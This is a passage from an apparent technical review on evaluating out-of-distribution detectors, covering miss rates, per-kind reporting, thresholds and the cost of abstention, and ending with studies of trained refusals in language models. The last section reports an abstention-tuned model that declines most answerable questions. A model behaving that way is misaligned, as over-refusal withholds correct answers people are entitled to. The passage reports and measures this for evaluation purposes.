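| Novel inputs caught | 76 + 8 = 84 | 19 + 32 = 51 |
| Novel inputs missed | 4 + 12 = 16 | 1 + 48 = 49 |
| False alarms | 495 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are novel | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Share of unflagged inputs that are novel | 0.17% | 0.52% |

In the first mix, a fifth of the novel inputs are unlike the auxiliary outliers, and they account for 12 of the 16 misses. In the second mix, the same detector misses three times as many novel inputs.

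An alarm is stronger evidence than the absence of one, even though most alarms are false and more than 99% of unflagged inputs are ordinary. Because 99% of all inputs are ordinary to begin with, the detector's contribution is how much it changes the odds that an input is novel. In the first mix, an alarm multiplies those odds by 0.84/0.05, or about 17, while no alarm divides them by 0.95/0.16, or about 6. In the second, the factors are about 10 and 2, so the absence of an alarm loses a larger part of its value.

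For inputs like the auxiliary outliers, an alarm and its absence are equally strong evidence, since an alarm multiplies the odds that the input is novel by 19 and the absence of one divides them by 19. For inputs unlike those outliers, an alarm still multiplies the odds by 8, but its absence divides them by only 1.6. The lack of an alarm should therefore hardly reassure someone worried about a kind of input that the auxiliary data don't contain.

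False alarms are also easier to find than misses. Held-out ID data are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, at least while conditions stay the same, but estimating the miss rate requires outliers that may never have been collected. In use, a person who checks the alarms will find the false ones, but the misses remain among thousands of unflagged inputs. A random check of 500 unflagged inputs would find about one novel input on average in the first mix and between two and three in the second, which is too few to tell the mixes apart reliably.

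An alarm is still only a reason to check an input. The input could be an ambiguous picture or a blurred dog, and in this example about six in seven alarms are false even in the more favourable mix.

### What an evaluation should report

A system that answers whenever there is no alarm will answer on every outlier it misses, so its evaluation has to measure misses on unfamiliar kinds of outlier. That means excluding whole kinds from both the auxiliary data and the tuning data. Roy and colleagues held out whole skin conditions, and Lunardi and colleagues went further by training on far outliers and testing on near ones, or the reverse.

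The scores should also be separate for each kind. Without auxiliary outliers, Lunardi and colleagues' time-series detector let through an average of only 2.12% of far outliers from the UCR archive. Their breakdown by type of recording shows how much that average conceals:

| Type of far outlier | Share let through |
|---|---|
| Spectrometer readings | 0.19% |
| Heart recordings | 1.34% |
| Human activity | 2.42% |
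| Motion | 13.53% |
| Audio | 13.61% |

A further group of mixed recordings had a rate of 1.41%. The detector did slightly worse on audio than on near outliers, where the rate was 12.91%, even though audio counts as a far outlier. The average would badly mislead a developer who expects audio, so the rate for the worst kind of outlier should be reported separately.

That figure needs enough test examples to be precise. If a detector catches 8 of 20 outliers of some kind, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 19% to 64%. If it catches 40 of 100, the interval runs from about 30% to 50%. Even a precise figure covers only the worst kind tested, and the worst kind encountered in use may be one nobody thought to test.

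The alarm threshold must not depend on the test outliers. Hofmann and colleagues set theirs using held-out in-distribution texts, but Choi and colleagues calculated their main error rates at a threshold that catches 95% of the test outliers. Choi and colleagues did not tune the weight λ for each set of outliers. They did tune two competing detectors on the whole test set, which was reasonable because it could only favour the competitors.

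The last requirement is accuracy on known classes in changed conditions, together with the share of inputs that the system answers. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 blurred pictures correctly. With abstention, it answers 700 and gets 630 of those right, which avoids 130 errors but withholds 170 correct answers. Abstaining is worthwhile here only if avoiding an error is worth at least about 1.3 times as much as giving a correct answer. Neither AUROC nor accuracy on ordinary images would show this tradeoff.

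OpenOOD v1.5, with its separate outlier classes and full-spectrum tests, nearly meets these requirements. Zhang and colleagues report averages for near and far outliers in the paper and results for individual test sets in an online table. Developers would still have to add the kinds of outlier they expect in their own application.

### Trained refusals in language models

Language models face a related problem when they learn to decline questions they can't answer. A few recent tests have measured whether this ability carries over from one kind of question to another. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state, to choose an answer or report that the question is unanswerable. After training on one reasoning task, αNLI, its abstention score ranked questions from another, HellaSwag, with an AUROC of 93%. But the decision rule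 transferred less well. A probe trained on a third task, MuSiQue, scored 0.682 on HellaSwag, below the 0.702 that the same language model reached when a prompt offered "cannot answer" as an option. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also found uneven effects across many kinds of question. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, generally improved detection of unanswerable questions, but not of those with too little context.

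A higher refusal rate on new questions may also reflect a general reluctance to answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align models, which had already been fine-tuned to abstain, on 1,000 new questions. The smaller model correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that fine-tuning, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The answerable questions it declined were only slightly harder than average. The other models in the test answered 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions.
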